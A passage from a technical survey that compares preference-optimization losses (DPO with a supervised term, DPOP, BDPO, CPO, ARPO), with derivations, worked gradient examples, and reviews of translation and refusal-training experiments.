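$$\beta s=\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}$$

At a beta of 0.1, a weight of 1 and a margin of zero, the two terms are equally strong for responses of 20 tokens. The preference term is stronger for longer responses and the supervised term for shorter ones. For 200 tokens, the supervised term becomes stronger once $s$ falls below 0.05, at a margin of about 2.9. For 1,000 tokens, the margin must reach about 4.6. For these longer responses, the averaged supervised term is weak during the early updates, when DPO changes the policy most per pair, and dominates only on pairs that the policy already separates well.

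Readers therefore need to know whether the loss is summed or averaged over tokens to interpret a reported weight. A weight of 1 on an averaged loss is equivalent to a weight of 0.005 on a summed loss for a 200-token response, and to 0.05 for a 20-token response. Averaging also favours short chosen responses, since each of their tokens gets a larger share of the supervised gradient.

### How much weight the term needs

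Razin and colleagues extend their analysis of likelihood displacement to losses with a supervised term. They take a single pair and training steps so small that the path is continuous, and show that the chosen log-probability changes at the rate that the original loss would give, plus

$$\alpha\,\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big\|^2$$

This addition is never negative, so the supervised term always works against displacement. Whether it is large enough depends on how similar the gradients of the two responses are. With $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, one small step changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

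$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\propto\beta s\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big)+\alpha\|g_w\|^2$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\propto\beta s\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)+\alpha\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$$

The second line shows that the supervised term also raises the rejected response when the gradients point in similar directions. In the earlier example of entangled gradients, the squared norms were 4 (chosen) and 9 (rejected), and the inner product was 5. With those numbers and $\beta s=0.05$, the changes per unit of step size are as follows, where $\alpha$ is the weight on a summed loss.

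| Weight $\alpha$ | Chosen | Rejected | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | −0.05 | −0.20 | +0.15 |
| 0.005 | −0.03 | −0.175 | +0.145 |
| 0.025 | +0.05 | −0.075 | +0.125 |
| 0.1 | +0.35 | +0.30 | +0.05 |
| 1 | +3.95 | +4.80 | −0.85 |

A weight of 0.005, equivalent to a weight of 1 after averaging over 200 tokens, slows the fall in the chosen response's likelihood but does not stop it. Between 0.0125 and 0.04, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls, as most people expect from DPO. Above 0.04 both rise, and above 0.15 the rejected response gains more than the chosen one, so the margin shrinks. The last row resembles Hong and colleagues' finding that training on chosen responses alone also made the rejected ones more likely.

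For a single pair, some weight always raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, unless the two gradients are parallel. (The two conditions on $\alpha$ are compatible whenever $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle^2<\|g_w\|^2\|g_l\|^2$, which is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.) But the range of suitable weights differs from pair to pair and shrinks in proportion to $s$ as the margin grows, so no single weight can be right for every pair throughout training. In the example, the range at a margin of 2 is only 0.003 to 0.0095.

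Cho and colleagues also found the loss sensitive to the weight. They plotted the loss against the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, for a reference model that gives them 0.4 and 0.1. With weights of 0.01 and 0.1, the plot closely resembled that of plain DPO, where lowering the probability of the rejected response reduces the loss regardless of what happens to the chosen one. A weight of 1 gave the desired shape, and a weight of 10 pulled the policy far from the reference model.

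With $\beta = 0.1$, cutting the rejected probability from 0.1 to 0.001 lowers the DPO loss by 0.20. Raising the chosen probability from 0.4 to 0.9 lowers it by only 0.04, but also lowers the supervised term by $0.81\alpha$. Raising the chosen response therefore reduces the total loss more than suppressing the rejected one only if $\alpha$ is above about 0.2, which accounts for the change between $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$.

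### A test on refusals

Razin and colleagues tested the supervised term in a setting where displacement does visible harm. They tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, the model wrote two responses. A judge model labelled each as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them.

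Plain DPO made the models less safe. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. In more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so lowering the probability of the rejected refusal often lowered the probability of the chosen one too. Some of the lost probability went to answers that complied with the request.

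Adding a supervised term to DPO prevented the fall in refusal rates without cleaner data, which is direct evidence that the term can counter harmful displacement in practice. Removing the problematic pairs worked better. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores (their measure of how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are) and trained with plain DPO. This raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Plain DPO also worked without displacement on a different set of responses, which came from a range of models and were labelled by people.

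The supervised term may have helped less because some pairs contained two responses that complied with the unsafe request. In those pairs the chosen response was itself unsafe, and a supervised term teaches the model to imitate it. Filtering tends to remove these pairs, along with pairs of two refusals, because both kinds have high scores. It leaves mostly pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer. The supervised term can keep the chosen response likely, but this helps only to the extent that the response is worth imitating.

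### DPOP and its gradient

DPOP has no supervised loss and subtracts a penalty from the margin instead. Hu and colleagues describe its purpose as keeping the chosen response likely in pairs that differ by only a few words, because DPO had been losing accuracy on such data. Write $u$ and $v$ for the log-ratios of policy to reference probability:

$$u=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)},\qquad v=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

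In the form that Cho and colleagues give, the loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m_P)\big],\qquad m_P=\beta\big[u-v-\lambda\max(0,-u)\big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model, $u$ is zero or positive, the penalty is zero and the margin is the same as in DPO. If it is less likely, $-u$ is positive and the margin becomes $\beta[(1+\lambda)u-v]$. With $s_P=\sigma(-m_P)$, the gradient is then

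$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\beta s_P\big((1+\lambda)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]\qquad(u<0)$$

The penalty multiplies the upward pull on the chosen response by $1+\lambda$ relative to the downward pull on the rejected one. It also lowers the margin, which gives the whole pair more weight in the update.

With a beta of 0.1, a $\lambda$ of 50, and log-ratios of −5 for the chosen response and −25 for the rejected one, the DPO margin is $0.1\times(-5+25)=2$. This makes $s$ 0.119 and the pull on each response about 0.012. DPO therefore has little further effect on this pair, although the chosen response is about 150 times less likely than at the start. The DPOP margin is $0.1\times(-5+25-250)=-23$, so $s_P$ is almost 1. The upward pull on the chosen response is $0.1\times51=5.1$, more than 400 times as strong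 as under DPO.

The next table compares this case with one where the gap is the same but the chosen response is more likely than under the reference model. Each cell gives the pull on the chosen response, then the pull on the rejected one.

| Loss | $u=-5$, $v=-25$ | $u=+5$, $v=-15$ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.012 / 0.012 | 0.012 / 0.012 |
| DPO+NLL, $\alpha=1$, summed | 1.012 / 0.012 | 1.012 / 0.012 |
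| DPO+NLL, $\alpha=1$, averaged over 200 tokens | 0.017 / 0.012 | 0.017 / 0.012 |
| DPOP, $\lambda=50$ | 5.1 / 0.1 | 0.012 / 0.012 |

The pulls in DPO and DPO+NLL depend only on the gap, so both methods treat the two cases alike. DPOP distinguishes them, which directly addresses the failure Guo and colleagues described, in which DPO does nothing to restore a chosen response once the margin is wide. While the penalty is active, DPOP is equivalent to DPO with a different pair weight plus a supervised term of weight $\beta\lambda s_P$. In the example, the supervised term has weight 5 on a summed loss. This term vanishes once the chosen response is back at its reference likelihood.

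In the table's first case, DPOP also pushes the rejected response down about eight times harder than DPO does. That response is already far below its starting likelihood, and Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect is strongest when training pushes down unlikely responses. The push is still small compared with the pull of 5.1 on the chosen response.

Razin and colleagues cover losses of this kind too, in a second result for a single pair. If a loss gives the chosen log-probability more weight than the rejected one, the difference adds a positive multiple of $\|g_w\|^2$ to the chosen response's rate of change. For DPOP below the reference level, the chosen response rises as long as

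$$(1+\lambda)\,\|g_w\|^2>\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$$

With $\lambda=50$, this can fail only if the norm of the rejected gradient is more than 51 times that of the chosen one. The condition does not depend on the margin or the response length, because the factor $\beta s_P$ multiplies both gradient terms. In DPO+NLL, the supervised term has a fixed weight, so its strength relative to the preference term changes throughout training.

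*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) uses the abbreviation "DPOP" for a different method. This method penalizes a third response, which the reference model generates by picking its most likely token at each step. The penalty applies only while the policy still assigns the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one.

### A floor rather than a target

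DPOP keeps the chosen response from losing probability, but does no more than DPO to raise it above its reference level. In the three-response example, a policy that gives *a*, *b* and *c* probabilities of 0.45, 0 and 0.55 has a DPOP loss of zero. The penalty is zero because *a* is exactly at its reference level, even though all the probability that *b* lost has gone to *c*, the worst response. DPO+NLL would still raise *a* in this case.

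Cho and colleagues make the same objection in general terms. Both DPO and DPOP reach their minimum when the rejected response has zero probability and the chosen response has any probability above zero. They report that in a small task with four prompts and four possible answers per prompt, the rejected responses strongly influenced DPOP, as they did DPO. This influence can make answers outside the data more likely. They also argue that DPOP's penalty becomes substantial only when the chosen response's probability is close to zero.

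That last claim depends on $\lambda$. With $\lambda=50$ and $\beta=0.1$, a fall in the chosen probability from 0.40 to 0.30 lowers the margin by 1.47. If the rejected response's probability doesn't change, the loss on the pair rises from 0.69 to 1.67. The gradient on the chosen response also jumps by a factor of 51 as soon as its probability drops below the reference level. A weak penalty would behave as Cho and colleagues describe, but a strong one acts well before the probability is near zero. Their point about the minimum holds for any $\lambda$, because the margin can still grow without limit as the rejected response becomes less likely.

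A floor on the chosen response's likelihood, as in DPOP, can be an advantage when the chosen responses are mediocre. If people or weaker models wrote them, the policy may already produce better answers, and a supervised term trains it to imitate the worse ones. DPOP's penalty applies only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. A response that started with a log-probability of −100 can stay there, which is still very unlikely. The penalty depends on the likelihood of the whole response, so some tokens can become less likely if others make up for it.

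### How far the chosen response can fall

Cho and colleagues propose a third way to protect the chosen response, which they call Bounded-DPO (BDPO). It leaves the chosen response alone and limits how much the loss can fall through the rejected one. In the margin, they replace the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\kappa\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\kappa)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x),\qquad 0<\kappa<1$$

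(They write $\lambda$ for $\kappa$.) The mixture always gives the rejected response at least $1-\kappa$ times its reference probability, even if the policy gives it zero probability. With $\kappa=0.5$, suppressing the rejected response can therefore add at most $0.69\beta$ to the margin, and the loss can fall further only if the chosen response becomes more likely. For a single pair, the loss reaches its minimum only when the chosen response has a probability of one.

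If training starts from the reference model on a single pair and the loss never rises, the margin cannot fall below its starting value of zero. The chosen response therefore keeps at least a fraction $1-\kappa$ of its reference probability.

The same assumptions give limits for the other losses. The chosen response can lose as much log-probability as the rejected one under DPO, but at most $1/(1+\lambda)$ as much under DPOP. With a supervised term, the preference part of the loss starts at $\log2$, or 0.69, and cannot go below zero, so the supervised part can increase by at most 0.69. The chosen response can therefore lose at most $0.69/\alpha$ units if the supervised loss is summed over tokens, or $0.69\,|y_w|/\alpha$ if it is averaged. The table gives the lowest possible log-ratio of the chosen response, at a beta of 0.1, after the rejected response has fallen by 25 or 200 units.

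| Loss | Rejected at −25 | Rejected at −200 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −25 | −200 |
| DPO+NLL, $\alpha=1$, summed | −0.61 | −0.69 |
| DPO+NLL, $\alpha=1$, averaged over 200 tokens | −22.6 | −138 |
| DPOP, $\lambda=50$ | −0.49 | −3.9 |
| BDPO, $\kappa=0.5$ | −0.69 | −0.69 |

A drop of 0.69 in log-probability halves the probability, and a drop of 3.9 divides it by about 50. The summed supervised term and BDPO thus firmly limit how far the chosen response can fall, DPOP sets a limit that loosens as the rejected response falls, and the averaged supervised term hardly sets one at all. These worst-case limits don't predict where the chosen response will end up, and an averaged term may still be enough when the two gradients are only mildly entangled.

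They also hold only for one pair at a time. In a real data set, an update for one prompt changes the probabilities of responses to others. Razin and colleagues work out when this does harm for single-token responses. Training on a second prompt's pair lowers the probability of the first prompt's chosen token if that token is the rejected one in the second pair. It can also do so when the two pairs share no tokens, if the second pair's chosen token is already more likely than its rejected token after the first prompt. Both results require the hidden embeddings of the two prompts to have a positive inner product, which was true of every pair of prompts they checked in one subset of the Persona data.

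Training on other prompts can therefore lower a chosen response's probability further than the table allows, which could produce a case like the worked example, with a log-ratio of −5, even under DPOP. When this happens, DPO's gradient weight on a pair with a wide gap is close to zero, the supervised term's weight stays the same, and DPOP's weight increases sharply.

### What a strong supervised term can cost

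Cho and colleagues object to DPO+NLL, arguing that a weight large enough to fix DPO lets the supervised term dominate. The policy can then overfit the chosen responses and move far from the reference model, contrary to DPO's original aim. Overfitting is a real risk, particularly when developers train on small data sets for several epochs. The objection about the reference model is weaker, since Hu and colleagues showed that with one label per pair, the minimizers of the DPO loss do not depend on the reference model either. A supervised term moves the policy away from the reference model towards the chosen responses. Depending on the data, this may or may not be better than moving towards whatever gains probability when both responses lose it.

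Zhao and colleagues provide a case where it was not. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three epochs, with and without a supervised term, using a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. A judge model then compared each trained model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

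| Judge and measure | Without supervised term | With supervised term |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, length-controlled win rate | 44.27% | 39.90% |
| GPT-4, raw win rate | 42.37% | 38.66% |
| Llama-3-70B, length-controlled win rate | 61.37% | 60.42% |
| Llama-3-70B, raw win rate | 58.94% | 58.94% |

The 4.4-point fall in the first row is several times the reported standard error of about 0.75 points for the model without the term. But with Llama-3-70B as the judge, the term made little or no difference, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

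Poor data are an unlikely cause. The chosen responses were the best of the model's own samples, so imitating them should not have made it worse. More plausibly, the likelihood term held the policy close to those responses when the preference term could have taken it beyond them. If so, a one-sided penalty should have done less harm, because it does nothing while the chosen response stays at or above its reference likelihood. Zhao and colleagues did not include DPOP in their comparison.

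## CPO: imitation plus a preference loss without a reference model

CPO drops the reference model that DPO+NLL and DPOP keep. Xu and colleagues developed it for machine translation, where the rejected translation in a pair is often adequate apart from a small fault, such as a missing phrase. They wanted to train a model to avoid these faults without running a second model.

### From DPO to the CPO loss

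The first step replaces the reference model in the DPO margin with a uniform distribution $U$, which gives every response the same probability. The two reference terms are then equal and cancel, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta;U)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m_C)\big],\qquad m_C=\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

"Uniform" has to mean uniform over whole responses. A model that picked each token uniformly at random would give a long response a far lower probability than a short one, so its terms would cancel only if the two responses had equal length.

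Like DPO, this loss allows both log-probabilities to fall. Xu and colleagues therefore add a constraint that keeps the policy close to $\pi_w$, the distribution from which the chosen responses come:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta;U)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]<\epsilon$$

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the constraint into a penalty, $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w\|\pi_\theta)]$, and they set $\lambda$ to 1. The KL divergence has two parts:

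$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}\big[\log\pi_w(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first part does not depend on $\theta$, so training can ignore it. The second is the negative log-likelihood of responses drawn from $\pi_w$, and the chosen responses in the data set provide an estimate of it. The result is the CPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m_C)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

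Setting the multiplier $\lambda$ to 1 is a convention. In a constrained problem, the correct $\lambda$ depends on $\epsilon$, which Xu and colleagues only require to be small. Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024) treat $\lambda$ as an adjustable weight in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*.

The KL divergence also runs in the opposite direction from the one in RLHF, averaging over the chosen responses instead of the policy's own. The penalty is large when the policy gives a chosen response a low probability. Other responses affect the penalty only by taking probability from the chosen ones.

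### What Theorem 1 proves

Xu and colleagues defend the uniform reference with a theorem. It concerns a version of DPO whose reference model is $\pi_w$, an ideal policy, instead of the starting model. According to the theorem, the DPO loss with this reference is, up to a constant, never larger than the loss with the uniform reference:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta;\pi_w)+C\ \le\ \mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta;U),\qquad C=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_w(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

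Minimizing the right-hand side would then minimize an upper bound on the left-hand side.

The proof assumes that $\pi_w$ gives the chosen response a probability of 1 and the rejected response a probability between 0 and 1. But probabilities sum to 1, so the rejected response must have a probability of 0. The log of that probability is minus infinity, so $C$ is also minus infinity. The DPO loss on the left is plus infinity, because the rejected response's log-ratio has a zero in the denominator. The left-hand side is therefore infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

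Taking a limit avoids this. Let the rejected response have a small probability $q$ under $\pi_w$, with the chosen response's probability still set to 1. For a single pair, the left-hand side becomes $\log(q^\beta+e^{-m_C})$, which approaches $-m_C$ as $q$ shrinks to zero. The theorem then says only that

$$-m_C\le\log\big(1+e^{-m_C}\big)$$

The bound holds for any number. The loss on the left has no sigmoid and no minimum, so it keeps falling at a constant rate as the margin widens, whereas CPO's preference term levels off at zero. The bound becomes looser as training succeeds in widening the margin, with the difference between the two sides growing from 0.69 at a margin of zero to about 5 at a margin of 5.

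A weaker theorem does hold with a finite constant. Suppose the reference gives the chosen response a probability $p$ and the rejected one a smaller probability $q$, both above zero, and write $a=\beta\log(p/q)$. Then

$$\log\big(e^{-a}+e^{-m_C}\big)\le\log\big(1+e^{-m_C}\big)$$

The left-hand side is the DPO loss for the pair minus $a$, and the two sides never differ by more than $a$. If beta is 0.1 and the reference model makes the chosen response 10,000 times as likely as the rejected one, $a$ is 0.92. The inequality holds even if the reference model isn't ideal, as long as it ranks the pair correctly. If it ranks the rejected response higher, $a$ is negative and the inequality reverses.

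Even the repaired theorem gives no reason to expect CPO to beat ordinary DPO, whose reference is the starting model. The preference term has a simpler justification that needs no bound, which is that it is exactly the DPO loss for a uniform reference. Against a uniform distribution, the KL penalty in RLHF equals a constant minus the policy's entropy, so the objective rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses. The best policy is then proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$ and retains nothing of the starting model. The supervised term has to keep the policy close to fluent text. Its derivation survives, because the expansion of the KL divergence works for any distribution from which the chosen responses are samples. (Xu and colleagues use the faulty assumption there too, but don't need it.)

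### How losing the reference changes the pair weights

Writing $s_C=\sigma(-m_C)$, the gradient of the CPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[(\beta s_C+1)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\beta s_C\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

The CPO gradient differs from the DPO+NLL gradient with $\alpha=1$ only in the preference weight $\beta s_C$, which depends on the current gap between the two responses rather than on how much that gap has changed since the start of training.

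Suppose beta is 0.1 and the starting model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −30. The CPO margin is −1 and the preference weight is 0.073. If the two log-probabilities are swapped, the margin is 1 and the weight is 0.027. DPO starts every pair at 0.05. CPO therefore puts more weight on pairs where the model's ranking contradicts the label. This seems sensible if the labels are right, but it also gives a high weight to mislabeled pairs that the model ranks correctly.

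A DPO pair has little effect once its gap has grown by about 29 units, whereas a CPO pair has little effect only once the gap itself reaches about 29. That takes an increase of 39 units for the first pair and 19 for the second.

But the gap between summed log-probabilities also depends on length. If the model gives each token an average log-probability of −0.5, a response of 80 tokens has a total of −40 and one of 60 tokens has −30. CPO may therefore treat a pair as wrongly ranked only because the chosen response is longer. The next table gives the starting preference weights for responses with this average, again with a beta of 0.1.

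| Chosen response | Rejected response | CPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 tokens | 60 tokens | 0.073 | 0.05 |
| 60 tokens | 80 tokens | 0.027 | 0.05 |
| 300 tokens | 200 tokens | 0.099 | 0.05 |
| 200 tokens | 300 tokens | 0.0007 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the preference term has almost no effect. This matters less for translation, the task CPO was designed for, because two translations of the same sentence tend to have similar lengths. Answers to open questions can differ by hundreds of tokens, so the model would learn from the preference term mainly on pairs in which the longer answer won.

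Hugging Face's *CPO Trainer*, a documentation page for the company's TRL training library, describes a variant that can avoid this. It combines CPO with SimPO, a reference-free preference loss that adds a target margin and allows length normalization. Averaging the log-probabilities over tokens gives all four pairs in the table the same margin. SimPO alone has no supervised term, but the combined version includes the one from CPO.

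### A sum or an average in the supervised term

The loss printed by Xu and colleagues sums the supervised term over tokens, so that term far outweighs the preference term, as in DPO+NLL with $\alpha=1$. If the supervised term were averaged over 80 tokens instead, its weight would be 0.0125, below both preference weights in the earlier example (0.073 and 0.027). Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists a "mean" negative log-likelihood of the chosen responses among the logged values, but doesn't specify whether the mean is over tokens or responses.

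Whether the supervised term is summed or averaged also affects how far the chosen response's log-probability can fall. With a summed term of this weight, the single-pair limit for DPO+NLL was 0.69 units. For CPO, it is 1.31 units for the pair at −40 and −30 and 0.31 with the values swapped, because the preference loss starts at a different value for each pair. Averaging over 80 tokens raises the 1.31 limit to about 105 units.

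### The translation experiment

Xu and colleagues started from ALMA-13B-LoRA, a 13-billion-parameter version of ALMA, and trained only 12 million added parameters for one epoch. The data cover translation to and from English for German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. For each source sentence in FLORES-200, a set of professionally translated sentences, they collected three translations: the human reference, one from GPT-4 and one from ALMA itself. They scored all three with two automatic metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET. The translation with the best average score became the chosen response, the worst became the rejected one, and they discarded the third. A small set of human-labelled pairs, which hardly affected the results, brought the total to about 22,000 pairs.

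They tested the models on data from WMT, an annual translation competition. XCOMET and KIWI-XXL are neural networks that estimate translation quality, here without using a human reference. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. The table gives averages over the five languages.

| Model | XCOMET, out of English | BLEU, out of English | XCOMET, into English | BLEU, into English |
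|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA-13B-LoRA | 92.76 | 31.87 | 86.74 | 35.82 |
| + SFT on chosen translations | 92.54 | 30.90 | 88.40 | 36.53 |
| + DPO | 92.25 | 30.87 | 86.58 | 35.28 |
| + CPO | 94.05 | 27.03 | 89.11 | 35.45 |

In translation from English, only CPO raised the XCOMET score above the starting model's, and it also beat GPT-4 (93.23) and the winning competition systems (93.78). Its KIWI-XXL score rose by more, from 82.66 to 85.74. In translation into English, supervised training alone achieved about 70% of CPO's XCOMET gain, so the preference term added less. On the next year's test data, XCOMET rose from 87.16 to 89.74 over six directions. Xu and colleagues also found that both parts of the loss contributed, and that adding the supervised term to DPO recovered most of CPO's advantage.

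These results hint indirectly at how the supervised term was scaled. If imitation had more than ten times the weight of the preference term, CPO should behave much like supervised training on the same translations. But in translation out of English, CPO lowered BLEU five times as much as supervised training did and moved XCOMET in the opposite direction. This fits an averaged supervised term better than a summed one, although differences in optimization may also have contributed.

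The quality of the rejected translations mattered too. When Xu and colleagues replaced them with copies of the chosen translations with words randomly deleted and swapped, the XCOMET score for translation out of English was only 92.80, about the same as before training. The model presumably made few such crude errors already, so learning to avoid them helped little.

### Better translations or higher scores

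The main objection to the experiment is that the same two metrics were used to select the training pairs and evaluate the result. A model could learn features that XCOMET and KIWI-XXL overrate without translating any better. The fall in BLEU for translation out of English supports this concern. Xu and colleagues use a published calibration in which an XCOMET gain of 1.24 agrees with human rankings of two systems about 80% of the time, and CPO gained 1.29. A BLEU difference of 3.35 agrees about 85% of the time, and CPO lost 4.84. XCOMET and BLEU therefore support opposite conclusions about whether CPO improved translation, with similar confidence.

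Xu and colleagues reply that BLEU is outdated for strong models, which can word a correct translation in many ways. They cite competition winners that scored 64 BLEU for Czech into English, far ahead of every other system, but did worse than GPT-4 on reference-free metrics. They also rebuilt the training pairs using only one of the two metrics. Pairs selected by KIWI-XXL alone gave an XCOMET score of 93.97 out of English, almost the same as with both metrics. This test is weak because the two metrics belong to the same family. Their results on BLEURT, a metric from outside that family, are more informative. The BLEURT score rose from 75.02 to 76.04 out of English and from 73.96 to 74.79 into English.

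The CPO paper also argues that if metric bias explained CPO's gain, SFT and DPO should have benefited too, since both used the same pairs. That doesn't follow, because a loss that fits the pairs more effectively will learn more of both real quality and the metrics' mistakes. DPO may have gained nothing because it learned little of either.

Human ratings are the most direct evidence of how CPO affects translation quality. Four bilingual speakers rated English translations of 400 Chinese sentences by the models before and after CPO, on a scale from 0 to 6, without knowing which model wrote which translation. The average rose from 4.86 to 5.16. The CPO model's translation was rated higher in 37.5% of cases and the starting model's in 22.2%, with ties in the remaining 40.3%. CPO therefore improved translation from Chinese to English. However, the raters did not compare CPO with SFT or DPO, and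 did not rate translations out of English, where BLEU fell most.

In an outside evaluation, Agrawal and colleagues had a professional linguist for each language pair rate five systems' translations of 200 source sentences. For English into German, XCOMET-XL, a smaller version of the metric, ranked the CPO-trained ALMA model second, ahead of GPT-4, but the linguist's average scores put it fourth. The differences between systems were not statistically significant, so this only suggests that the metric overrates the model. For Chinese into English, the linguist gave the model 66.0 out of 100 and GPT-4 79.1, so even if CPO improved the model, it had not caught up with GPT-4 on these sentences.

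### The same loss on other pairs

Agrawal and colleagues also trained a different translation model, TowerInstruct-7B, with CPO. For each sentence, they used XCOMET to select the best and worst outputs from up to six systems, which gave them 18,000 pairs. For comparison, they trained the same model on Xu and colleagues' pairs. The table shows results for translation out of English. chrF is similar to BLEU but compares characters, and MetricX is a Google metric where lower scores are better.

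| Training | chrF | XCOMET-XL | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct-7B | 52.25 | 85.32 | 1.78 |
| + CPO, pairs from Agrawal and colleagues | 52.95 | 86.43 | 1.59 |
| + CPO, pairs from Xu and colleagues | 49.87 | 86.35 | 1.42 |

With the new pairs, CPO improved all three scores, including a neural metric that was not used to select the pairs. This is good evidence that CPO's gains extend beyond one model and one metric family. It also shows that CPO does not always reduce overlap with human references.

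Translations became significantly longer after training on the older pairs, which Agrawal and colleagues attribute to the data. GPT-4 wrote about 45% of the chosen translations, and these were longer on average than the rejected ones, so the model may have copied GPT-4's style. CPO's pair weights could have added to the increase in length, since they favour pairs with a longer chosen response. A DPO run on the same pairs would test this, but Agrawal and colleagues did not report one.

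### Weakening the rejection of similar translations

*X-ALMA* (Xu, Murray and colleagues, 2024), the main successor to CPO, attributes problems with preference training to the loss as well as the data. It extended the ALMA approach to 50 languages and found that preference training pushed the model's wording away from that of the chosen translations. The paper calls this over-rejection and attributes it to rejected translations that share most of their words with the chosen ones.

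Their remedy, Adaptive-Rejection Preference Optimization (ARPO), multiplies the rejected log-probability in the CPO margin by a factor $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

$$m_A=\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\tau\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x),\qquad\tau=\min\big(e^{\eta z}-1,\ 1\big)$$

Here $z$ is the absolute difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token, and $\eta$ is set to 1.5. Once the averages differ by 0.46, the factor reaches 1 and the loss becomes the ordinary CPO loss.

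For two 50-token translations with average token log-probabilities of −0.5 (chosen) and −0.6 (rejected), and a beta of 0.1, the CPO margin is 0.5. The gradient of the preference term pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, each with a strength of 0.038. Under ARPO, $\tau$ is 0.16. If we hold it fixed when taking the gradient, the upward push is 0.088 and the downward push is 0.014. The upward push is larger than in CPO because shrinking the rejected term makes the margin negative, which raises the pair's weight. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the rejected response drops out and the whole loss trains the model only to imitate the chosen one.

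However, $z$ compares only the likelihoods of the two translations. If their average log-probabilities are the same, ARPO hardly pushes the rejected one down, even if its wording is completely different and it is clearly worse.

Xu, Murray and colleagues compared the methods on translation between English and Estonian, Finnish, Japanese, Georgian, Korean and Chinese. They used the model's own translations as the rejected examples and human references as the chosen ones. For languages with plenty of data, the chosen examples also included GPT-4o's corrections of the model's output. They did not use an automatic metric to select the pairs.

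| Training | BLEU, out of English | XCOMET-XL, out of English | BLEU, into English | XCOMET-XL, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.5 | 80.3 | 32.1 | 77.4 |
| + CPO | 22.2 | 79.9 | 26.5 | 77.0 |
| + ARPO | 27.8 | 81.3 | 32.2 | 78.4 |

CPO didn't help here. XCOMET-XL fell slightly and BLEU fell by four to six points. Many of the chosen translations were human references, so copying GPT-4's style can hardly explain the whole drop. ARPO did better and differs from CPO only in the factor $\tau$, which suggests that the push against the rejected translation caused the drop.

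The results for TowerInstruct are compatible with this. Nearly half of the rejected translations in the pairs from Agrawal and colleagues came from NLLB-54B, an older system with a different architecture, so training penalized another system's output more often than the model's own. This probably did less damage to wording the model needed for good translations than penalizing mostly its own output would have. If so, CPO is riskier when the rejected responses are the model's own near misses, which are the errors CPO was meant to correct.

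Another response is to choose better pairs without changing the loss. *CRPO* (2025) selects pairs for ALMA-7B using a score that combines confidence and reward, trains on them with DPO, and uses the triplets from Xu and colleagues as a baseline.

### Uses beyond ordinary translation training

*Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* (Browder, Duh and colleagues, 2026) applies a statistical framework for judging the quality of model-generated text to models trained with CPO.

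Krastev, Hamar and colleagues (2025), in *InPars+*, applied CPO to web search. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write a query that a given document would answer, and used the generated queries to train a second model that reorders search results. As in the translation experiment, each document had three candidates, written by a human, a larger teacher model and Llama itself. An automatic score for how well each query matched the document determined the best and worst candidates.

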